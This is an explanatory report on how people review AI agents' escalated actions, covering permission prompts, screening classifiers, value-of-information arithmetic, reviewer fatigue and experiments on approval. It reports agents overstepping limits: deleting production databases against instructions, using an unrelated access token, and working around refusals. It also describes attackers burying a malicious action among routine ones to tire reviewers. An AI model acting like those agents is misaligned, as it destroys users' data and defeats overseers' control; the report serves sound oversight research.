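# Human review of AI agents' decisions: when to decide directly and when to consult a decision-support tool

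## What a reviewer decides when an AI agent stops for approval

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, as well as producing text. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the agent finishes or needs something from a person.

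Most of an agent's steps need no human attention. A few could destroy data, spend money or send something that can't be recalled, and the usual safeguard for those is to make the agent stop and hand the choice to a person. That choice is an *escalated decision*, and the person who approves, refuses or changes it is the *reviewer*. Engineers and lawmakers often call this arrangement a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's reviewer is often the same person who set the task, and so has to check the work while also wanting it finished. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that simply adding a person to an automated process is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

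### One request, from trigger to prompt

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company asks an agent to remove whatever nobody uses from its systems and reduce the storage bill. The agent lists the tables in the company's database and searches the code for each table's name. One name, `invoices_old`, doesn't appear anywhere in the code. The agent concludes that nothing uses the table and prepares a command to delete it.

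The agent may stop here because of a rule outside it that checks each command before it runs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a common order for such rules: prohibitions apply first, then permissions for low-risk actions, and anything neither set covers goes to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarises Singapore's governance framework for agents, which lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user. Deleting a table of invoices is plausibly both high-stakes and irreversible.

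Users can write rules of this kind themselves, but they tend to write rules that leave the decision for later. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, let people without software backgrounds choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of consequence, including deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule guarantees a prompt but doesn't determine whether the user should approve the action.

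An agent may also stop because it judges that it should check with the user. This safeguard is weaker than a rule that holds the command back, even when the user has explicitly told the agent to ask first, because the agent may not follow the instruction. The rule works whatever the agent concludes, provided the rule recognises the command. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, an agent working for a small firm called PocketOS ran into a credential that did not match. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), instead of asking, it found an access token in an unrelated file and went on to delete the firm's production database and its backups.

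Increasingly, a second model screens an agent's actions before they reach a person. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In automatic mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that automatic mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The human reviewer therefore receives fewer requests, and those are presumably the difficult ones.

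### What the reviewer can and cannot see

Suppose a rule catches the deletion. The reviewer sees a prompt with the command, `DROP TABLE invoices_old`, a one-line description ("Remove unused table") and buttons to approve or refuse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a fuller screen, with a colour that marks how hard the action is to undo, a button for modifying it, and an expandable panel with the agent's reasons and earlier steps. But even on that screen, "unused" is the agent's conclusion, although it looks like a fact about the table.

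The *originating workflow* is the agent's run that produced the request, including its instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and reasoning. The agent had much of this in its *context*, the information that a model or a person has in view when judging. The reviewer's context is the approval prompt plus whatever they already know about the company.

A reviewer could find some of the missing facts by carefully reading a full log of the agent's work. The log might show that the agent searched only one of the company's three code repositories, or mistook the live database for a test copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists the second kind of error, in which an agent mistakenly believes a shared resource is for testing, among the ordinary causes of dangerous actions. Other facts won't be in the log because the agent never came across them. For example, the finance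 team may read the `invoices_old` table once a quarter from a script on somebody's laptop, or the nightly backup may have skipped that table since last spring.

An approval prompt can leave out information the reviewer needs, such as the history of a file or the effects of a command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The file's history makes the action forbidden, but an ordinary prompt doesn't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and finds uninformative approval prompts among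 the causes in 31 of them. These prompts showed the command but not its effects, which the user needed to know. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### Four possible answers

The reviewer can approve the deletion. This saves the company some storage if the table is unused, but the company loses the data if the table is still in use and has no backup. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish whether the user recovered, the harm was at least partly permanent.

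The reviewer can refuse, which is safer than approving, but the agent may still reach the same result another way. An agent that may not drop a table might empty it instead, or move the rows to a file and delete the file next week. One developer told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, of refusing several requests until the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Most prompts have one button for both refusing a single action ("don't run that command") and refusing the whole approach ("leave the invoices alone"). Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish the two.

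The reviewer can change the request. Renaming the table and waiting until after the next quarterly close would tidy up almost as well, and anything that still depends on the table would fail visibly while the data was still there. Some people choose to carry out the action themselves. For example, the developer whose refusals the agent worked around also asks agents why they want to delete something and, if the reason is sound, prefers to delete it by hand.

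The reviewer can also ask for analysis first. A person or tool then checks when the table was last read, whether a backup exists and who owns the data. This takes time, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how much harm a wrong deletion would do.

A *direct decision* is an approval or refusal that the reviewer makes from what is on the screen and what they already know, without further analysis. *Decision support* is a tool that gives the reviewer evidence, checks, critiques or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them, at least formally. The EDPS describes how Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using software in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently went along with the software.

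*Separate decision support* runs outside the originating workflow and does not receive the agent's conversation or reasoning. In the case of `invoices_old`, a checking tool that receives the agent's whole conversation also receives its true report that a search of the code found nothing, and may well conclude that the table is unused. A separate tool that receives only the table's name, the proposed command and access to the database's own records has to determine independently who has been reading the table. It might find the finance team's login in those records, but it might also lack information the agent had, such as the company's earlier agreement to retire the table.

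### Actions, plans and judgment calls

Deleting `invoices_old` is a *single action*. Whether anything depends on the table is a question of fact, and somebody could answer it with enough investigation.

The agent could instead have given the reviewer a *plan* at the start: list the tables, look for those with no references in the code, archive them, and delete the archives after thirty days. Claude Code has a mode in which the user reviews and edits the intended steps before the agent carries them out. People seem to engage more with plans than with single permission prompts; Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single prompts. A plan also exposes errors of method, such as relying on the code search alone, that a prompt about one table hides. However, the reviewer approves the plan before anyone knows which tables it will affect. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence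 that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, though the agent may act differently.

A *judgment call* is a choice with no single right answer. Suppose everyone agrees that no program uses the table, but it holds the only easily searchable copy of ten-year-old invoices. Whether the company should pay to keep it depends on how much the company values the convenience, which no log records. Such questions are common. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped on its own in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Seeking approval before an action accounted for 11%. Decision support can set out the options in a judgment call and their consequences, but there may be no error for it to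 catch.

### Approving beforehand and watching

In all these cases the agent waits for an answer. It can instead keep running while a person watches and can step in. Bengio and colleagues call the first arrangement in-the-loop approval and the second on-the-loop monitoring. Some products use both. For example, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and has a "watch mode" that requires the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

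Watching works when mistakes unfold slowly or somebody can reverse them. If an agent is rewriting a document badly, its user has minutes to notice. Dropping a database table can take less than a second, and the deletion of PocketOS's production database and backups took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Someone who can only interrupt the agent will in practice find out about actions like these after they happen.

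### How reviewers go wrong, and how to measure it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a reviewer to act on wrong advice, such as approving a request because the prompt wrongly describes the table as unused. It can also lead the reviewer to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. If the agent marks three of its forty proposed deletions as risky, the reviewer may study those three and approve the other thirty-seven unchecked, including `invoices_old`. A decision-support tool can cause either error as easily as the agent can.

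*Anchoring* is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgment. It doesn't depend on trusting machines, since a colleague's casual "that one's dead, I think" would have the same effect. A reviewer who first reads that a table is "unused" tends to look for reasons to doubt that instead of asking what the table is for. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with repeated approval requests. If the request about `invoices_old` is the sixtieth of the afternoon and the first fifty-nine were harmless, the reviewer is less likely to read it carefully.

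The *catch rate* of a reviewer or tool is the share of harmful actions it stops, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions it stops. The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore report approvals of legitimate requests alongside approvals of unsafe ones.

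A reviewer that catches more dangerous actions usually also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic published figures for the two-stage automatic reviewer in Claude Code. The quick first stage, tuned to block when in doubt, caught about 93% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a small sample. It also blocked 850 (8.5%) of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one blocks. Adding it reduced the false alarms to 40 (0.4%), but the catch rate fell to 83%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed deletion would do and how much disruption a false alarm would cause. In Claude Code a false alarm causes little disruption, because the block goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way after a single retry. The disruption would be greater if a person had to answer each one.

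For the reviewer looking at `invoices_old`, we need evidence to determine when a direct decision is sound, what a separate tool would add, and how much anyone can rely on a reviewer who is hurried, tired or inclined to believe the agent.

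## Theory: when further analysis is worth its cost

Whether a reviewer should ask for more analysis before ruling on `invoices_old` depends on the *value of information*, which is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after the answer arrives. The expected loss is the average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. More analysis is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision and the expected reduction in loss outweighs the delay and effort.

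Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984). Claude Shannon's earlier measure of information depends only on how probable an event is, but someone making a decision also needs to know what is at stake. Howard pointed out that if losing all your assets on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense.

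Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity in advance. The most anyone should pay for this is the expected profit with the revelation minus the expected profit without it. In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid, and its best bid gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs would add 1/96, learning the rival bid would add 27/96, and learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. A paper by James Matheson in the same collection extends the method to the value of further analysis or computation. Further analysis is closer to the reviewer's situation, since the database's records already exist and somebody only has to examine them.

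### The arithmetic for one table

Suppose that 2% of deletion requests like the one for `invoices_old` would do harm. Refusing a harmless deletion costs 30, in pounds or any other consistent unit, for wasted storage and later cleanup. Correct decisions cost nothing. A separate checking tool has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

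Of 1,000 such requests, 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless. The tool gives a warning for 16 of the harmful requests and 98 of the harmless ones, so only 14% of its 114 warnings are correct. It clears the other 886 requests, and 4 of those (0.45%) are harmful.

With no backup, a harmful deletion costs 1,000. If a reviewer without a tool approves everything, the 20 harmful deletions cost 20,000, or 20 per request. Refusing everything would cost 980 × 30 = 29,400, or 29.40 per request, so the reviewer should approve.

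With the tool, the reviewer can treat the two groups differently:

- After a warning, approving all 114 requests would cost 16 × 1,000 = 16,000. Refusing them costs 98 × 30 = 2,940, so the reviewer should refuse.
- After a clear result, approving all 886 requests costs 4 × 1,000 = 4,000. Refusing them would cost 882 × 30 = 26,460, so the reviewer should approve.

The total is 2,940 + 4,000 = 6,940, or 6.94 per request. Consulting the tool therefore saves 20 − 6.94 = 13.06 per request, before subtracting the cost of using it. If each minute of delay and effort costs 1, the reviewer should be willing to spend up to thirteen minutes per request consulting the tool.

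Now suppose a backup exists, so a harmful deletion costs only 50, the price of restoring the table. Approving everything costs 20 × 50 = 1,000, or 1 per request. Approving the requests that the tool warns about would cost 16 × 50 = 800, while refusing them would still cost 2,940. The reviewer should approve even when the tool warns, so consulting it is worth nothing. A reviewer who refused those requests anyway would pay 2,940 for wrong refusals and 4 × 50 = 200 for missed harm, or 3.14 per request, about three times the cost of never consulting the tool.

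| Average cost per request | No backup (harm costs 1,000) | Backup (harm costs 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20.00 | 1.00 |
| Refuse everything | 29.40 | 29.40 |
| Always obey the tool | 6.94 | 3.14 |
| Make the best use of the tool | 6.94 | 1.00 |
| Most that consulting is worth | 13.06 | 0 |

The results differ because the loss from harm determines how sure the reviewer must be before refusing. If *p* is the probability of harm, *H* the loss from harm and *R* the loss from a wrong refusal, the expected loss is *p* × *H* from approving and (1 − *p*) × *R* from refusing. Refusing is therefore better when *p* is above *R* / (*R* + *H*). This threshold is 30/1,030, or 2.9%, without a backup and 30/80, or 37.5%, with one. A warning raises the reviewer's estimate of *p* from 2% to 14%, which is enough to justify refusing without a backup but well below the threshold with one.

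### Where the tool stops being useful

The tool is most valuable at intermediate stakes. With the same error rates, it is worth nothing until the loss from harm reaches about 184, because below that the reviewer should approve despite a warning. Its value peaks at 20.58, when the loss is 1,470 and an unaided reviewer would be indifferent between approving and refusing. When the loss exceeds 6,615, the tool is again worth nothing, because it misses one harmful request in five and a clear result no longer justifies approval. The reviewer should then refuse or find a better tool.

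A reviewer won't know that the chance of harm is exactly 2%, but a rough estimate is often enough. If there is no backup and harm would mean a loss of 1,000, the tool has some value when the chance of harm is between about 0.4% and 12%. The reviewer only needs to judge whether the chance is in that range and, if so, whether the tool's expected benefit outweighs the delay.

Instead of analyzing further, the reviewer may also be able to make a backup before the deletion, which turns the no-backup case into the backup case and reduces the average cost from 20 to 1. If the backup costs less than 5.94 to make, this is better than even a free consultation. Renaming the table before deleting it could have much the same effect.

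Checking whether a backup exists is also a kind of analysis. Suppose the odds that one exists are even. Checking alone is worth nothing, because an unaided reviewer should approve either way. Consulting the tool without checking is worth 5.46. Doing both is worth 6.53, because the reviewer then knows when to act on a warning. Howard found the same effect in the bidding problem. It suggests checking for a backup first, because if there is one, the reviewer can approve without running the tool.

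*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the general rule that consulting a tool has value only if at least one possible answer would make a different action preferable. An answer that greatly improves the reviewer's estimate of the risk still has no value if it leaves the best action unchanged.

Shah and colleagues apply the rule to the reverse arrangement, in which an AI system decides and may consult a person. They combined an AI classifier for chest X-rays with readings by five radiologists, who each looked for five conditions in 500 images. The radiologists' readings considerably improved the predictions. When both kinds of error were treated as equally bad, readings that improved a prediction more also tended to be worth more to the decision, for all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When the only change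 was to treat a false positive as five times as bad as a false negative, just 7 of the 25 combinations had any estimated decision value. Even among the cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the reading would not have changed the action in 97.4%.

### Why real reviewers may gain less

The saving of 13.06 is an upper limit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as what a signal would save if the person used it optimally, and notes that people may misread AI advice or give it too much or too little weight. The reviewer who obeys the tool despite having a backup gives it too much weight. Reviewers may also give it too little, because six out of seven warnings in the example are false. If a frustrated reviewer with no backup dismisses half the warnings at random, the saving falls by half, to 6.53. The calculation also takes the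 tool's catch rate as given, but that rate will be lower if the tool tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

A tool can also lead a reviewer to skip checks they would otherwise have made. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice and can then choose whether to spend effort on further checking. In this model, more informative advice sometimes leads to worse final decisions, because it can make the person confident enough to skip a valuable check without being accurate enough to replace it. This comparison covers only the quality of the decision, not the effort the advice saves.

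This harm cannot arise in the model when there are only two possibilities, such as "in use" and "not in use". But `invoices_old` might be unused, in use by the finance team, or unused but under a court order to preserve it. If a tool finds no recent reads, the finance team is unlikely to be using it, and the reviewer may then feel safe and never ask the lawyers. *Does AI Help or Harm?* therefore recommends that audits of AI advice record what people went on to check, as well as what they decided.

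### When a practised reviewer can decide at once

The 2% in the example is the chance of harm for deletion requests in general, but a reviewer may know something about this table. A database administrator who ran the migration that replaced `invoices_old` might rightly put the chance at 0.2%. The tool is then worth nothing, even without a backup, because approving would still be the better choice after a warning. But an administrator who feels just as sure may be overconfident. If the chance is really 2%, skipping the tool gives up a saving of up to 13.06.

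Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when a professional's quick judgment deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular, valid cues and the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

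Klein's best-known research was on firefighting commanders. The commanders usually considered only one option, though Klein and colleagues had expected them to choose between two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible response and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the response, and they moved on to the next idea only if that failed. Klein calls this a *recognition-primed decision*. It worked because the commanders had more than a decade of experience to draw on, and because burning buildings show real signs of what is about to happen.

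Some escalated decisions give the reviewer quick and frequent feedback. A programmer who approves an agent's edit and sees the tests fail a minute later learns something about edits of that kind, and this may happen dozens of times a week. After enough practice, the programmer can probably judge routine edits at a glance. Speed can also matter. If an agent asks to disconnect a server that an intruder is using, every minute of analysis gives the intruder another minute. An engineer who has handled many intrusions should probably answer without further analysis, but someone facing their first has no such skill to rely on, however urgent the request.

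The deletion of `invoices_old` fits both conditions poorly. The prompt describes the table as "unused" whether or not the agent is right, so the wording is not a valid cue. If the reviewer wrongly approves, the first complaint may come at the end of the quarter and may go to somebody else. If the reviewer refuses, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have done harm. Harmful requests are also rare. At a rate of 2%, a reviewer who handles ten such requests a week will see about ten harmful ones a year. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar difficulty with personal loans. Few borrowers default, so loan officers learn little from experience about which ones will. They recommend algorithms for that task.

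Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein use psychologist Robin Hogarth's term *wicked environment* for settings where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. One example is an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands in between, and so infected the patients. Approving deletions is a milder case. Nearly every approval seems to go well on the day, including some of the harmful ones, so a reviewer can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

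Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a direct decision is safe. Kahneman and Klein note that it often reflects how coherent the available information is, which can mislead people when the evidence is flimsy and repetitive. In an approval prompt, for example, the table's name may end in `_old`, the description may call the table unused, and the agent may explain that no code refers to it. The description and the explanation rest on the same search, and the agent may have first suspected that the table was unused because of its name, so these are not three independent reasons to approve.

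Expertise in one part of a job doesn't guarantee expertise in another. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A database administrator may know what a deletion command will do but not know who in finance still needs the table. A reviewer should therefore consider whether they have practised this kind of decision. Familiarity with the agent may not be enough, since habits learned from one model may not suit its successor.

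Reviewers can't build this sort of skill for judgment calls through practice, because there may never be an outcome that shows whether they were right. Once the options and their drawbacks are clear, someone who knows the company's priorities can reasonably decide.

A reviewer can also look for problems quickly, without a full analysis. Kahneman and Klein both favour the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. A reviewer could do the same with an agent's plan. Someone who imagines an angry phone call from the finance director, for example, may well think of the quarterly script.

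### From one decision to a queue

The arithmetic so far covers each request in isolation. A reviewer with sixty requests in an afternoon can't spend thirteen minutes on each, and effort on one may leave less attention for the next. In a related machine-learning problem called *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces learning to defer back to work from 1970 on models that decline to answer when they are unsure. That earlier approach ignores how accurate the person is. If a model has a 60% chance of correctly judging an obscure command and the available reviewer has a 55% chance, passing the command on makes a correct judgment less likely. Learning to defer therefore compares the two. In its simplest form, the model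 decides the case when it is more likely to be right than any of the available people, and otherwise the case goes to the person most likely to be right.

The rule, applied literally, could send every case to the team's best expert. DeCCaF, a system built by Alves and colleagues, limits how many cases each person can take in a given period, such as a day. One part of the system estimates the probability of fraud, another estimates each analyst's chance of judging a case correctly, and an optimiser assigns the whole batch within the limits. The system also weights some errors more heavily than others. In the main setting, missing a fraud counted about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest customer.

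Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, the analysts were simulated, and each one's accuracy depended on the case but did not fall with fatigue over the day.

FALCON removes that last assumption. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give each simulated expert an accuracy that rises during a short warm-up and then declines as cases accumulate. Only the cases that go to the expert cause fatigue. The system chooses whether to defer each case based on the case itself and how many cases the expert has already judged. It may decide a moderately difficult case itself so that the expert is fresher for a harder one later. The earlier arithmetic would now have to include both the minutes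 a consultation takes and the slight harm it does to later judgments.

FALCON did better than methods that assume experts don't tire, and its advantage grew with fatigue. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy, averaged over different ways of dividing the work between the AI and the expert. On one set of everyday images, when the expert's accuracy stayed above 80%, FALCON averaged 79.6% and the best alternative 78.8%. When the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, FALCON averaged 72.4% and the best alternative 67.4%.

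These experts were simulated too. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a decline taken from real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, and FALCON still performed best. But the model treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, so it can't show how much a break would help. The experts also classify cases in the AI's place, which is a slightly different job from judging an action that an agent has already proposed and often justified.

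### Can more human review make an agent less safe?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies these ideas to agents that ask for approval. Turan built a screener that uses fixed rules and a language model to give each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically, and a person reviews the rest. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed, but it gives the reviewer more to read.

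Turan assembled 125 actions that coding agents might propose, such as installing a package, deploying to a test server or running a disguised deletion command, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. To see how much such labels depend on the judge, Turan also had three AI personas label the same actions. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. No human reviewers took part, so the result shows that AI models with different instructions disagree about risk, but not how much people would disagree.

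Turan ran the screener on all 125 actions but simulated the person reviewing them. The simulated reviewer gets tired according to a formula. If *n* is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and *C* is their capacity, their reliability is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and a floor of 20% at the 65th. From then on, the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

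Under this formula, the safest policy sends only some actions to the reviewer. At a capacity of 25, escalating everything let 57% of dangerous actions through. Escalating 64% of actions gave the best result, but 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. The screener scored some of these too low to escalate, and the tired reviewer approved the rest.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at the best rate | Danger that gets through when everything is escalated |
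|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, an extra request does harm by making the reviewer less likely to catch dangerous requests that come after it. Suppose a harmless request arrives while the reviewer's reliability is falling, with twenty dangerous ones still to come. It lowers the chance of catching each of them by up to two percentage points, so the reviewer catches up to 0.4 fewer on average, and reviewing the harmless request does nothing to offset that loss.

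An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. Turan simulates a cautious system that escalates 88% of routine actions. With 50 routine actions as cover, the reviewer has handled about 44 requests by the time the malicious one arrives, and approves it 40% of the time. A system that escalates only 26% of routine actions keeps the reviewer fresh until the attacker has sent about 100 of them. This defence works only if the screener scores the malicious action high enough to escalate it, which might not happen if the action is well disguised.

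Turan assumed the fatigue curve, including the two-point decline and the 20% floor, without fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from this assumption. A reviewer who declined more slowly, or took breaks, might do best when everything is escalated. Experiments with people supervising agents, described in the next section, have since measured how performance changes over a session.

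The mix of actions is also unusual. Turan counts both "needs approval" and "block" as dangerous, which makes 83 of the 125 actions, or about two-thirds, dangerous. A reviewer who can handle only 25 requests well is bound to miss many of the dangerous ones. In the deletion example, only 2% of requests were harmful, so a good screener could in principle fit most of them within the same capacity. The 64% therefore doesn't show how much a real system should escalate. The simulation better supports adding reviewers. Raising the capacity from 25 to 50 reduced the danger that got through at the best rate by 20 percentage points, whereas choosing the best rate at a capacity of 25 reduced it by 15.

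When a reviewer's attention is limited, the system has to choose which requests to send for review. Shah and colleagues ranked X-rays by how much a radiologist's answer was expected to improve the final action. Unlike ranking by the AI's uncertainty, this method accounts for the stakes. It made better use of scarce reviews when radiologists' answers often changed the action. When they rarely did, it worked about as well as choosing the cases closest to the threshold between actions. In a queue of forty table deletions, this method would put tables without backups ahead of those with them, even if the agent were equally unsure about every deletion.

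## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Turan's simulated reviewer stops one dangerous action in five even when its fatigue is highest. Human testers in an Anthropic experiment did worse from the start. Each of 1,053 people saw one clearly dangerous command while doing coding tasks, and 910 (86%) approved it.

### One dangerous command per session

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not in their own code. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier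 that screens actions in Claude Code's automatic mode.

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester allowed, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
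| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A team that stopped a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is little more than half a percentage point higher than the classifier alone. If the testers had been equally likely to refuse every command, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

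Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. A tester who stayed as alert as they were at the start would still approve five out of six dangerous commands, so breaks and shorter queues could not have prevented most of the failures.

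The decline may also have occurred because testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, and so may make up more of the group that reached 50. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

### Did the testers fail to notice, or not care?

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. Almost nothing is lost when a throwaway environment is wiped, so a tester could sensibly approve a command that was certain to delete everything. The vendor recorded only the testers' answers, so the 13.6% does not separate people who never read the command from people who read it and had no reason to object.

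The software practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues adjust their oversight to the risk, the importance of the task and the time available, so the testers would probably have taken more care with their employer's live database. But other features of the test could have made them do better than they would at work. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a command like `DROP TABLE invoices_old` looks like routine cleanup.

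Each tester saw only one planted command. This is realistic, since dangerous requests are rare, but it means we can't tell whether about a seventh of the testers read every prompt or all of them read about a seventh of their prompts. An employer could send risky requests to the people who reliably read everything, but only if the first explanation is right.

Anthropic was studying its own product and published the experiment in the announcement that made automatic mode the default, so it had a commercial reason to welcome this result. The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these. The classifier did slightly worse (83%) on the dangerous actions from real sessions.

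More seriously, Anthropic doesn't give a false alarm rate for either the classifier or the testers in this experiment. Blocking nine commands in ten at random would have matched the classifier's 89%, though its low false alarm rate in Anthropic's separate test makes that explanation very unlikely. People can't be raising many false alarms either, since Claude Code users refuse only 3% of permission prompts. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused a dangerous command about 5% of the time, hardly more often than users refuse prompts of any kind.

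The classifier is probably better at this job than a person clicking through prompts, though its advantage may be smaller than the experiment suggests when people care about the work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if people read much more carefully when the stakes are high, which this experiment could not test.

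Developers also have other chances to catch a mistake. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. A developer who approves a bad edit may still spot it in the finished code, but a later review can't recover a deleted table that has no backup.

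### A group that refused far more often

People approving an assistant's everyday actions did much better in an experiment by Yan, who also reports both kinds of error. Yan gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day with an AI assistant that proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks, and Yan calls them *overreach*.

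One group of 34 participants approved or refused every action individually. They caught 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions through, a false alarm rate of about 6%. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. So quick decisions by untrained people aren't always as poor as the 13.6% suggests.

Several differences between the experiments could account for the gap:

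- Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day, and someone who has just refused two requests is likely to look hard at the third.
- The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money, so participants didn't have to work out what a command would do.
- Participants had no other job to finish.
- Yan had asked them beforehand which kinds of action an assistant should take automatically, ask about or never take, which probably put them on the alert.

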